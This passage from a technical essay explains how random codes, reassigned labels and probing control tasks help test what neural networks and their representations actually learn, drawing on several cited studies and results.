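The codes also need to be distinct. If a circle and a star share a code, the input no longer determines the answer, and the experimenter has removed information by mistake. If each of 26 letters were assigned a code drawn independently from the 2,600 with three active bits, about 12% of codebooks would contain a duplicate. Curto and colleagues avoided duplicates by redrawing any codeword they had already used.

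Pairwise distances are the hardest property of real descriptions to match with random codes. Real descriptions often come in clusters, with some pairs so close that a network confuses them. Random codes of the same length and sparsity lack these clusters and may be easier to learn for that reason alone, which would hide a benefit of the real descriptions.

| Arbitrary code | Dimension | Length or number of active bits | Distances between codes |
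|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | number of items | one active bit | all equal |
| Random orthogonal | at least the number of items | length 1, nearly all units in use | all equal |
| Random binary, fixed number of active bits | free choice | same for every item | vary by accident |
| Real codes, bits shuffled separately in each | as in the real codes | as in the real codes | differ from the real ones |
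| Real codes, reassigned to other items | as in the real codes | as in the real codes | same set of distances, between different items |

Reassigning the same codes among the items gives the most closely matched control because the list of codes doesn't change. Anything computed from the codes alone, including their clusters, stays the same. A difference in score must therefore come from how well the codes fit their items, or from chance.

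Randomly reassigning codes to items makes no difference if the codes are all equally far apart, as one-hot codes are, because no assignment can put related items closer together than unrelated ones. With few items, a random assignment may keep much of the original structure. Suppose the real codes for circle, square, triangle and star are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Of the 24 possible assignments, 8 preserve every distance, because they only flip bits or swap the two positions. A single random draw would therefore leave the structure intact a third of the time, so the experimenter should use several draws and check how much each one changes the distances. If an item has many descriptions, such as 500 photographs of one dog breed, they must all be reassigned to the same new item, or they will no longer identify it.

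The experimenter must also decide what counts as an item. In the example with coloured shapes, each of the sixteen combinations could have its own one-hot code. This code fully determines the shape, so the input contains all the information needed in Shannon's sense, and a network can learn the four training combinations perfectly. But nothing in training distinguishes the twelve held-out codes from one another, so the network's four output probabilities, averaged over many runs, are the same for all twelve. Each shape is the right answer for three of the twelve, so the expected score is 25%, the same as for a network without any input.

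Alternatively, the experimenter could use four codes for the colours and four for the shapes. Then the units for "red" and "square" are each active in training, and only their pairing is new. This input contains the task variables, so it works as an oracle input, and a low score on it means something different from a low score with sixteen separate codes.

### The identity rule

Arbitrary codes are especially informative when the rule depends only on whether two items are the same. In *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, Tupper and Shahriari (2016) consider an artificial language of two-letter words in which AA and CC are good and GA and EH are bad. Someone who has seen a few examples will presumably accept YY and reject YZ, even if no earlier word contained Y or Z.

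Tupper and Shahriari trained networks on the 24 words AA, BB through XX, rated 1, and on 48 random words made of two different letters from A to X, rated 0. They fed each word to the network as two 26-bit codes side by side, using 52 input units. The networks had one to three hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 units. After training, they tested the networks on words that included YY, ZZ, YZ and ZY.

Averaged over 40 runs, the networks with one-hot codes gave AA a score near 1 but YY and ZZ only about 0.3. Other words containing Y or Z scored between roughly 0.3 and 0.5. Extra hidden layers did not help. A third of the training words were good, so a score of about 0.3 is expected from a network that can use only the overall frequency of good words.

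The input contained enough information to apply the rule, because two letters are the same exactly when their codes are the same, and this holds for Y and Z as much as for A and B. A hidden unit can detect that unit k is active in both halves of the input, so 26 hidden units, one for each letter, would be enough to recognise every good word. Networks with 256 hidden units could therefore represent the rule, but they did not learn it during training.

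### Why the unit for an unseen letter does not learn

We can see what goes wrong by following one weight through training. Let x_i be the value of input unit i, and let w_ji be the weight from that unit to hidden unit j. The total input to hidden unit j is

a_j = b_j + Σ_i w_ji x_i

where b_j is a constant that the network also learns. If L is the loss, the chain rule gives the gradient for the weight:

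∂L/∂w_ji = (∂L/∂a_j) · x_i

For a letter that never occurs in training, x_i is 0 in every training case. The gradient is therefore always 0, however large the error, and gradient descent leaves the weight at its random starting value. Momentum doesn't change this, because it accumulates past gradients, which are all 0. Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, also leaves the weight unchanged. Weight decay would shrink the weight, but in the same way for every unseen letter.

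At test, YY and YZ both activate the Y unit in the first half of the input. In the second half, YY activates the Y unit and YZ activates the Z unit. Nothing in the network marks the two Y units as belonging to the same letter. The scores for YY and YZ can differ only because of the weights from the second-half Y and Z units, which are still random numbers from the same distribution. YY may score higher than YZ in a single run by luck, but the two must have the same average over many runs.

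The argument carries over to random orthogonal codes if the optimiser is plain gradient descent. Each training case changes a hidden unit's incoming weights by a multiple of the input vector, so the total change is always a weighted sum of training inputs. A code orthogonal to all the codes seen in that half of the input has a dot product of 0 with this sum, so the network responds to it with its starting weights, as it does to an unseen one-hot code.

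*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) describes a related task, used by Marcus in 1998, in which a network has to copy a binary number from input to output. The test set contains odd numbers, whose last digit is a feature the network has not seen. People naturally copy every digit in the same way, but standard feedforward networks have no such preference. People and networks receive the same digits, so they differ in inductive bias. The paper argues that a modified architecture can exploit the structure of the task, and networks with built-in comparison units do this for the identity rule.

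### The invariance theorem

Tupper and Shahriari prove a more general result that does not depend on following individual weights. They treat a learning algorithm as a function 𝓛(D, w) that takes training data D and a word w and returns a rating for w. A symmetry σ is a one-to-one map from the set of words onto itself. Applying σ to the data changes the words but leaves their ratings alone. The theorem has two conditions:

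1. The training data are invariant: σ(D) = D.
2. The algorithm is invariant: 𝓛(σ(D), σ(w)) = 𝓛(D, w) for all D and w.

If both hold, then 𝓛(D, w) = 𝓛(D, σ(w)), so the algorithm gives w and σ(w) the same rating. The proof takes one line:

𝓛(D, w) = 𝓛(σ(D), σ(w)) = 𝓛(D, σ(w))

The invariance of the algorithm gives the first equality and the invariance of the data gives the second.

For the identity rule, let σ swap Y and Z in the second position and leave everything else unchanged, so that YY becomes YZ. If no training word has Y or Z as its second letter, σ does not change the training data. An algorithm that is also invariant under σ must then rate YY and YZ equally, so it cannot have learned the rule.

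The theorem covers cases that the argument about gradients misses. Suppose we add AY and AZ to the training set, both rated bad. The second-half units for Y and Z now receive gradients and their weights change. But σ only swaps AY and AZ, so the data are still invariant, and the theorem still rules out a difference between YY and YZ. If we add AY without AZ, the data are no longer invariant and the theorem doesn't apply, though the network may still fail.

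Neural networks start from random weights, so 𝓛(D, w) varies from run to run. Tupper and Shahriari therefore also prove a version for average ratings, which requires the algorithm to be invariant only on average. D'Inverno, Brugiapaglia and Ravanelli (2023), in *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning*, restate the theorem for the whole distribution of ratings. In their version, the ratings of YY and YZ over many runs have the same spread as well as the same average.

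Whether a network meets the second condition depends on the codes. With one-hot codes, exchanging Y and Z in the second position swaps two input units. The algorithm is invariant to this swap as long as the starting weights of both units come from the same distribution and the optimiser treats all units alike. With random orthogonal codes, the exchange is a reflection of the input space that mixes many units. The matrix I − (y − z)(y − z)ᵀ, where y and z are the codes for Y and Z, swaps these two codes and leaves every other code unchanged. The algorithm is then invariant only if this reflection preserves the distribution of the starting weights and every optimiser step maintains that symmetry.

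| Part of the procedure | Invariant with one-hot codes? | Invariant with random orthogonal codes? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian starting weights, mean 0, equal variance | yes | yes |
| Independent uniform starting weights | yes | not in general |
| Stochastic gradient descent | yes | yes |
| L-BFGS, the optimiser in the 2016 experiments | yes | yes |
| Adam | yes | not in general |

Adam fails the test for orthogonal codes because it rescales each weight separately. The outcome of training therefore depends on which directions the input units represent, and a reflection changes those directions. According to D'Inverno and colleagues, earlier work extended the impossibility result to Adam under certain conditions on the encoding.

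An algorithm that violates the second condition may still fail. D'Inverno and colleagues studied graph neural networks, which represent a two-letter word as two connected nodes and apply the same pair of weight matrices to both. They conclude, from a theorem and experiments, that such networks cannot generalise to unseen letters when trained by stochastic gradient descent on orthogonal codes, even though the shared weights treat the two letters alike, which might be expected to help.

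The theorem needs both conditions, so changing either the training data or the learner might repair the failure. Tupper and Shahriari illustrate this with a language in which a word is good if its sonority (roughly, how close each sound is to a vowel) rises or stays level, so BA is good and AB is bad. If the training words all have level sonority and each occurs in both orders, reversing the letters leaves the data unchanged. An algorithm with no preference for either order must then rate BA and AB equally. They note that a few words with rising sonority could be enough for the algorithm to learn the rule, so its failure is not necessarily a defect. In the identity task, repairing the data would require training words that together cover almost every letter of the alphabet, so changing the learner is more attractive.

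### Accidental overlap between codes

Random binary codes usually fall outside the theorem. A linear map that swaps the codes for Y and Z and leaves the other 24 unchanged is a reflection only if each of those 24 overlaps as much with Y's code as with Z's, which is unlikely for random codes. Experiments are therefore needed to determine the outcome.

Tupper and Shahriari repeated their test with random 26-bit strings, drawing new ones for each of the 40 runs. The networks scored YY and ZZ above 0.5, higher than with one-hot codes, but they gave the same scores to YZ and ZY. Testing only YY and ZZ might have made this look like partial success.

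*Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2021; experiments first reported in 2020) compared three encodings over 40 runs: one-hot vectors, random orthogonal vectors and binary codes with three active bits. The networks generalised to the unseen letters only with the binary codes, and then only partly.

Overlap between codes can explain this success even if the network has not learned an abstract rule of identity. Suppose the code for Y has bits 4, 11 and 19 active. No training word contains Y, but other letters use the same bits. C may use bit 4, and M may use bit 11. From CC, the network can learn that bit 4 in both halves indicates a good word, and from MM it can learn the same about bit 11. YY has three matching pairs of bits, all of which occurred in training. A word such as YZ will usually have one matching pair or none.

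This mechanism works only if each of Y's three bits appears in the code of at least one training letter. A given bit appears in the codes of about 2.8 of the 24 training letters on average, and the chance that it appears in none is about 5%. The chance that all three of Y's bits appear is about 85%. So in most runs, although the experimenter has held out Y as an item, the network has seen each of its bits in training and only their combination is new.

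Networks can fail even when the codes overlap, as they do with the longer random strings, possibly because those strings overlap too much. If all 26-bit strings are equally likely, each letter has on average 13 active bits and shares half of them with any other letter, so a good word has only about twice as many matching active bits as a bad one. With three active bits per letter, a good word has three matches and a bad one has 0.35 on average, which makes the difference much easier to detect.

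An experimenter should therefore check how much the test codes overlap with the training codes before crediting a network with an abstract rule. One way is to reserve some bits for the test letters. The weights on those bits then receive no gradient, and any success that depended on shared bits should disappear. Another is to compare runs in which training covered Y's bits well with runs in which it did not.

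### Random vectors for chemical elements

Materials scientists have used arbitrary codes to test whether chemical knowledge improves predictions. Researchers often describe a compound by averaging properties of its elements, such as atomic weight and electronegativity, weighted by how much of each element it contains. Murdock and colleagues replaced these properties with 200 random numbers per element. Table salt, for example, would receive half of sodium's random vector plus half of chlorine's. The average still depends on the compound's elements and their proportions, but sodium's vector is no closer to potassium's than to chlorine's.

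Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2022) tested this code and several engineered feature sets on prediction tasks from five earlier publications in *Random projections and Kernelised Leave One Cluster Out Cross-Validation*. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees, and held out a random 20% of each dataset. They also compared each feature set with a random projection of the same size, made by multiplying the list of element proportions by a random matrix. This comparison separates the benefit of the chemical information from the effect of having more dimensions.

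On most tasks, the engineered features had little or no advantage over random projections. The code with 200 random numbers per element performed within 5% of a one-hot style code that gives the average, sum, range and variance for each element, despite having 68% more dimensions. On datasets of more than about 3,000 compounds, the random code performed about as well as Magpie, a widely used feature set derived from properties such as atomic number and weight.

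The exception was the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry a current. Here the engineered features were clearly better. Dataset size does not explain why, because the band gap training sets ranged from 599 to 37,639 compounds. Durdy and colleagues suggest that band gap data are so widely available that researchers may have used them to test new feature sets. If so, the features could have an advantage because their designers chose them with this task in mind.

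The test compounds in these results were held out at random, so most presumably contain elements that also occur in the training set. A model can learn how copper behaves from other copper compounds, so it only needs a code that identifies copper, and a random vector does that. If the experimenter removed every copper compound from training, copper's random vector would carry no information about its behaviour, but a vector of its real properties would still be close to silver's. An arbitrary code may therefore work well for elements seen in training and be useless for a new one.

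### Reassigning codewords to classes

Arbitrary codes can also serve as targets. In an error-correcting output code, each class has a codeword of several bits, and a separate yes-or-no predictor learns each bit. The system then picks the class whose codeword best fits the predictions. Researchers had usually assigned codewords to classes at random. Dietterich and Bakiri tried several random assignments in 1994 and found no significant difference in accuracy.

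Evron, Onn and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes*, kept the codebook fixed and varied only which codeword each class received. Ten classes allow about 3.6 million assignments, but only 511 ways to divide the classes into two groups. They trained one predictor for each division and combined these predictors to evaluate every assignment. For handwritten digits, with one codebook of eight-bit words, the worst assignment reached about 77% accuracy and the best about 88.5%.

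Much of the difference depended on whether similar classes had similar codewords. When they did, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, rose from about 29% on average to about 32.5%. It fell to about 25.5% when dissimilar classes had similar codewords. A bit that has the same value for cats and dogs is easier to learn than one that separates them and groups cats with lorries.

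Evron and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is a good model for the control because it compares random assignments of codewords to classes with assignments that preserve the similarity between classes and assignments that break it. They used one codebook of 20-bit words and measured the similarity of classes by comparing word embeddings of their names. They found the structured assignments with a search that repeatedly swapped the codewords of two classes. Many of these assignments were more than 10 standard deviations from the average random assignment in how well they preserved similarity. They then trained linear predictors with 10 assignments of each kind. The predictors trained with similarity-preserving assignments were significantly more accurate than those trained with random ones.

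Such extreme assignments almost never turn up by chance. Random assignments are all about equally unrelated to the classes, which helps explain why Dietterich and Bakiri saw so little variation. Comparing a few random assignments shows how much the score varies by luck, but not what a meaningful assignment could add. As expected, the assignment also made little difference in Evron and colleagues' experiments for a codebook whose codewords were all equally far apart.

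The results for similarity-breaking assignments show that some codes do worse than arbitrary ones. A real description can also do worse if it groups the items in a way that conflicts with the task. Colour did this in the shapes example, where the network trained on pictures scored 0% and the network with arbitrary codes would have scored 25%.

### What equal scores leave open

If a network does better with the real codes than with well-matched arbitrary ones, it has used how the real codes relate to the items. If the scores are equal, it has gained nothing from those relations on this test, though they may still exist and be relevant to the task.

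*A Generative Approach for Wikipedia-Scale Visual Entity Recognition* (Caron, Iscen and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of target code for naming what a picture shows. One kind consisted of random numbers, and the other of fragments of the item's name, so that two species of colobus monkey shared part of their codes. On ImageNet-LT, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, accuracy was 80.8% with random codes and 80.9% with name-based codes. On another collection with 1,000 classes, it was 84.7% with random codes and 84.8% with name-based codes.

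The structure in the names did help when the network had to choose among six million Wikipedia entries, where accuracy was 11.4% with random codes and 14.4% with codes based on names. The relative advantage of the name-based codes also grew as training data became scarcer, from 14% with the largest training set to over 1,000% with a fifth of the data. In the two earlier results, there were few classes and plenty of examples, so the network could evidently memorise an unrelated code for each class, and the structure made no difference to the score.

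If the scores are equal, the experimenter should therefore run a harder test before dismissing the real codes. The test can use fewer training examples, include more items, or hold out whole items so that memorised codes are of no use. The experimenter can also check that the scores are not both close to 100% or both close to the minimum, where even a large difference between the codes would not show.

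A network can also use real descriptions as if they were arbitrary codes. Durdy and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts whether a material becomes superconducting at a temperature above a certain threshold. The model might rely on the number of d electrons (electrons in a particular type of orbital) if trained on chemical properties, or on the presence of copper if trained on a plain list of elements. The number of d electrons may matter in its own right, or it may only indicate that the material contains copper. Both models could reach the same score on familiar compounds, and they would differ only on materials where the number of d electrons doesn't indicate whether copper is present.

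## Random labels and the capacity of the probe

Suppose a network calls the red square a circle, but a probe trained on its frozen encoder names the shape correctly. The probe's training labels state the shape, so it may have learned to work out the shape from other information in the representation, which the rest of the network never learned to do. Its success therefore does not show that the network had the information it needed and learned the wrong rule.

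Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* uses a camera to illustrate that a probe can learn a task the encoder has not learned. We can train a network to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but nobody would say the camera had learned to recognise them. The article also describes a toy language with three parts of speech and an encoder that emits only two symbols, so the encoder cannot distinguish all three. If the representation also reveals which word it stands for, as real representations usually do, a probe can memorise each word's part of speech from the training labels and so separate all three classes.

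The same can happen with the coloured shapes. An encoder might keep all sixteen combinations apart without grouping them by shape. A probe trained on pictures of all sixteen only has to memorise sixteen answers to name the shape in any new picture of them. It could equally memorise any other labelling of the combinations. A control task measures how well the probe can memorise arbitrary labels.

### How to build a control task

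Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed the method for part-of-speech tagging. Their data came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 tags. They distinguish a word type, such as "run", from its tokens, which are its individual occurrences in the text. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a random tag for each word type. Draw the tags with the same frequencies as in the real corpus, so that guessing works about equally well in both tasks.
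2. Give every token the random tag of its word type, whatever the context, in both the training text and the test text.
3. Train a probe of the same kind as before, with the same settings and the same frozen representations, to predict the random tags.
4. Subtract its test accuracy from the accuracy of the probe trained on the real tags. The difference is the selectivity.

No encoder can have learned the random tags in advance, so the probe has to identify each word from its representation and memorise the word's tag, which it can do only for words in its training text. Its highest expected accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose word type also occurs in training, plus the share made up of other tokens that it guesses correctly by chance.

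Some tasks need a less direct way of assigning random answers. In dependency edge prediction, the probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, so the number of possible answers varies with sentence length. Hewitt and Liang therefore randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word.

### What the subtraction shows

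Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context. The table gives accuracy in per cent and selectivity in percentage points.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
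| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so almost all of the extra capacity was useful only for memorising. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 12.2 points on the random ones.

Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it barely changed these results. With dropout of 0.4, the probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 93.4% on the random tags. This is probably because dropout discourages a network from learning patterns that hold only in the training data, and a memorised tag is still correct when its word appears again in the test text. Training on fewer sentences worked better for part-of-speech tagging, because the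 probes needed fewer examples to learn the real tags than to memorise the random ones.

The 92.8% on random tags shows that the large probe could have memorised most of the real tags, but not that it did, so selectivity does not measure how much of its 97.3% on the real tags came from memorisation. A representation organised by part of speech could produce that score, and so could one that mainly identifies words. The linear probe's result is more informative because that probe could memorise far fewer arbitrary tags. Any accuracy beyond what it could memorise must depend on how the representation arranges the words, for example by placing nouns near other nouns.

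Selectivity is also hard to compare between tasks. For dependency edges, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The control requires the probe to memorise one of only three rules for each word, while the real task requires it to relate words to each other, so the negative selectivity doesn't mean that ELMo contains no grammar.

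### One random label per item or per example

In a control task, each item has the same random label in training and at test. Many researchers instead shuffle the labels across individual examples, so two occurrences of the same item usually get different labels. The two methods test for different faults.

| | One random label per item | Labels shuffled across examples |
|---|---|---|
| Does a memorised label help at test? | yes, for familiar items | no |
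| Expected test score | between chance and the share of familiar items | chance |
| A high test score indicates | a probe that can memorise items | test answers leaking into the procedure |

Shuffling labels across examples detects leaks that occur after the shuffle, such as choosing features using the test labels or leaving test cases in the training set, because these can let the probe beat chance even on random labels. It misses leaks that come from similar examples. If recordings of one patient appear in both the training and test sets, and their labels are shuffled separately, identifying the patient doesn't help the probe predict the label. Giving all of a patient's recordings the same random label will expose the overlap, because a probe that can identify the patient can reuse the label from training. If no patient appears in both sets, the score should be at chance.

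Chen, Wei and colleagues (*From Seeds to Semantics*, 2026) shuffled labels across examples but called the result a control task. They studied image generators that turn random noise into a picture in a fixed series of steps, and trained probes to predict from the noise how a classifier would label the finished picture. On a ten-class dataset, the probes were right 47.0% of the time for the pictures that the classifier labelled most confidently. When the labels were shuffled within each confidence group and each part of the data split, accuracy fell to 10.03%, against 10% for chance.

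Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that memorisation does not explain the probes' success, but they did not need to shuffle the labels to show it. Each test noise pattern is new, so a probe could not have used a memorised answer even with the real labels. The near-chance result with shuffled labels is better evidence that the scoring was sound. It also does not show how much of the computation the probe did itself. Chen and colleagues prove that the noise fully determines the label, so a sufficiently powerful probe could in principle reproduce the whole generator and classifier. Their claim is only about usable information.

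They also point out that an estimate of information will be slightly above zero even when the labels are random. For K equally frequent classes and n test cases, the estimated share of the label's uncertainty that the predictions remove averages about

(K − 1)² / (2n · ln 2 · log₂ K)

With ten classes and 2,000 test cases, this is 0.9%, so an estimate of that size is no evidence that the representation contains any information about the label.

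### The case for the most powerful probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that a control task is trivial. A lookup table solves it without learning any parameters, by returning the tag that the word had in training or, for a new word, the most frequent tag. If 3% of the test tokens are new words and a tenth of those have the most frequent tag, the table is right 97.3% of the time. The control task also doesn't resemble real language, because it always gives "love" the same tag, even though "love" can be a noun or a verb.

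Both points are compatible with the purpose of control tasks, which is to measure how far a probe can act as a lookup table. But the second point limits what high selectivity shows. Most words are unambiguous, so a selective probe can score well on a representation that contains hardly any information about context.

Pimentel and colleagues also question penalising memorisation, since it is part of knowing a language. They would choose the most accurate probe, however complex. Any probe's average loss on new cases is at least as high as the true remaining uncertainty about the answer, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest estimate of the mutual information.

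In one of Hewitt and Liang's examples, a probe with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while a linear probe more often gave the correct tag, singular proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe combined separate signs of a plural and of a name to draw a distinction that the representation may not make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe was more accurate overall, so a researcher who relies on the simpler one will misjudge the representation more often.

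The right probe depends on what we want to measure. The most powerful probe is best for estimating Shannon information, but Pimentel and colleagues show that the answer is then known in advance, because the representation is almost certainly a one-to-one recoding of the sentence and so has the same Shannon information about grammar. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language rather than of the network.

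To diagnose a failure, we need to know what the later layers could easily have extracted, and a probe that can memorise many labels may make information look easier to extract than it is. Pimentel and colleagues agree that ease of extraction deserves study, but they don't offer a measure of it.

### Control functions

Their alternative keeps the real labels and changes the representation. A control function c removes some of the information from a representation R. In their experiments, it replaces the vector that BERT produces for a word in context with a fixed vector for the word alone. The gain is the additional information that R provides about the tag T:

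G = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

The gain cannot be negative, by the data processing inequality. To estimate it, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 multilayer probes on each kind of input, kept the one with the lowest penalty on validation data for each, and compared the penalties of the kept probes on test data.

They used fastText word vectors, which are learned from large amounts of text, and a one-hot code for each word. The table gives their results in bits for four of eleven languages.

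| Language | Penalty with BERT | Penalty with fastText | Penalty with one-hot codes | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.44 |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.52 |

BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute BERT's negative gains over fastText to the difficulty of recovering the word from BERT's vector with a limited training set. Conditional probing reduces this problem because the probe also receives the word vector.

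The choice of control function matters as much as the choice of probe. BERT's large gain over one-hot codes in every language doesn't show that its use of context is responsible. A one-hot code gives the probe no information about a word absent from the tagged text, whereas fastText can place the word near similar ones. In Turkish, fastText gained 0.65 bits over one-hot codes, more than BERT did.

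### How far the two criteria agree

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a representation that contains the property and a probe that has learned the task. They write the probe's average penalty as

H(T) − I(T;R) + D

where D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. The first term is fixed by the labels. A low penalty can therefore come from a representation with a lot of information about the tag or from a probe that fits the true probabilities closely.

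"An Information Theoretic View on Selecting Linguistic Probes" argues that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways of choosing a probe. If we measure selectivity by cross-entropy loss instead of accuracy, the errors of both methods have the same form. Each is a difference between two KL divergences, apart from terms that don't depend on the probe.

Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments support this less well than they suggest. They ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by selectivity in accuracy and by gain in bits, and report that the two rankings "highly agree". But the rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, were only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They consider these values good because they are close to the correlations of 0.06 to 0.18 they found when they ranked the settings by a single criterion, once in accuracy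 and once in bits. Those correlations are themselves low, so they are a weak standard. The most direct test of their derivation would be the correlation between the two criteria with both measured in bits, which they do not report.

The equivalence also applies only to choosing among probes for one representation. When we compare representations, the control penalty depends partly on how much uncertainty about the random label remains once we know the representation. If labels are shuffled across examples, they are independent of the representation, so this uncertainty is the same for every representation. It can differ between representations if each word type has its own random label, because the representation helps to identify the word and therefore its label.

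### Control accuracy depends on the representation

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found a large effect of this kind in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate probe. This method learns a prefix, a series of vectors placed before the text, that makes the frozen language model GPT-2 output the label itself. They ran the part-of-speech control task on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. All figures except selectivity are accuracy in per cent.

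| Method | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 | Selectivity on trained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 48.75 | 35.76 | 40.81 |
| Multilayer probe | 69.58 | 45.71 | 24.43 |
| Learned prefix | 74.48 | 7.66 | 19.80 |

Control accuracy was lower on the untrained copy of GPT-2 than on the trained one with all three methods, so it does not measure only the probe's own ability. The prefix had the lowest selectivity on the trained network, which would normally suggest that it had learned the task by itself, but on the untrained network it scored barely above the 6.58% that a constant guess would achieve. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

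A probe can memorise a tag for each word only if it can tell the words apart, so anything that makes words easier to identify raises its accuracy on random tags. Hewitt and Liang saw this when they compared ELMo's two layers. The linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags with the first layer and 96.6% with the second, but its accuracy on random tags fell further, from 71.2% to 65.2%. They suggest that the first layer's small advantage on real tags may arise because it makes words easier to identify, rather than because it represents part of speech better.

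An experimenter can use selectivity to compare probes on one representation if the probes receive the same input. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the linear probe received only GPT-2's last layer, while the multilayer probe received a learned mixture of all layers, so capacity may not explain all of the difference between them. Comparing encoders requires the accuracy on both the real and the random labels, because a representation can gain selectivity just by making items harder to identify.

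If the items are few enough, a more direct test is to hold some out when training the probe. With the coloured shapes, the experimenter could train the probe on twelve combinations, with each shape in several colours, and test it on the remaining four, where memorised answers for the twelve would not help.

### Random labels with a realistic distribution

Random labels make a fair comparison only if they are about as easy to guess as the real ones. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, show what happens when they are not. They trained models to predict things' properties from BERT's word embeddings, using lists of properties that people had written. One list, the McRae norms, has 541 nouns and 2,526 properties, such as "bird" for "raven". Each noun has only about 13 properties, so nearly all entries in the noun-by-property table are zero.

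The F1 score compares the model's ten highest-ranked properties for each noun with the true list. It combines the share of predictions that were correct with the share of true properties that the model found.

| Properties to predict | F1, McRae norms | F1, Buchanan norms |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Random, same number for each noun or other word | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Random numbers in every entry | 0.01 | 0.01 |

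On the McRae norms, the real properties seem to be 25 times as predictable as random numbers, but they are only two and a half times as predictable as random properties with realistic sparsity. The embeddings cannot explain why the model scores higher on these random properties than on random numbers, because they have no connection with properties assigned at random and the test words were not in the training set. The most likely explanation is that some properties remained much more common than others, so a model could score by predicting the common ones for every word. If all 2,526 properties were equally common, ten guesses would include only about 0.05 correct ones on average, for an F1 of about 0.005. Training the same model on a constant input would show how well it can score from property frequencies alone.

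When Herasimchyk and colleagues gave the model the McRae properties themselves as input, it reproduced them with an F1 of only 0.27. BERT's score of 0.25 is therefore close to the most this method could achieve, even though it is low on a scale from 0 to 1. With the random properties as both input and target, the F1 was 0.13.

An average score can hide the loss of an important kind of information. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced the category of each noun, so that a raven might become a fruit or a building, but left its other properties unchanged. The F1 fell from 0.25 to 0.23. To test whether a representation contains a particular property, an experimenter should therefore randomise and score that property separately.

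### Choosing the best layer

Researchers often train a probe on every layer and report the best result. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, did this with every second layer of four language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions, which were written in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. The training set contained textbook versions of 400 questions. For each model and style, they reported the layer with the highest AUROC on the test set.

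As a check, the probes were retrained on shuffled correctness labels. Their AUROC averaged 0.488 over all layers, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But the best layer for each model and style scored between 0.497 and 0.622, with an average of about 0.557. The reported scores with real labels also came from the best layers, so they should be compared with 0.557, not 0.488.

Picking the best layer raises the score even when no layer contains anything useful. The textbook test set had 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. If a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, the standard error of its AUROC is approximately

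√((100 + 100 + 1) / (12 × 100 × 100)) ≈ 0.041

A single layer will therefore score 0.5 on average. The best of sixteen independent layers will score about 1.77 standard errors higher on average, or 0.57. Neighbouring layers have similar representations, so their scores are not independent and the increase should be smaller.

The correction leaves a clear result for textbook answers. The best layers averaged 0.775 with real labels and 0.539 with shuffled ones, a margin of 0.236, compared with 0.287 if we subtract the average over all layers. The evidence is much weaker for clinical notes. The best layers scored between 0.607 and 0.681 with real labels on the held-out questions, and between 0.546 and 0.612 with shuffled labels. This comparison is rough because the two sets of clinical-note scores may not come from the same test cases.

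The experimenter can avoid inflating the probe's score by choosing the layer on separate validation questions. If they choose it on the test set instead, they must repeat the selection with shuffled labels, taking the highest score across the same layers on the same test set. The same applies to choosing the best token position, probe size or training setting. The experimenter also needs several shuffled runs, because a single run gives only one of the scores that chance can produce.

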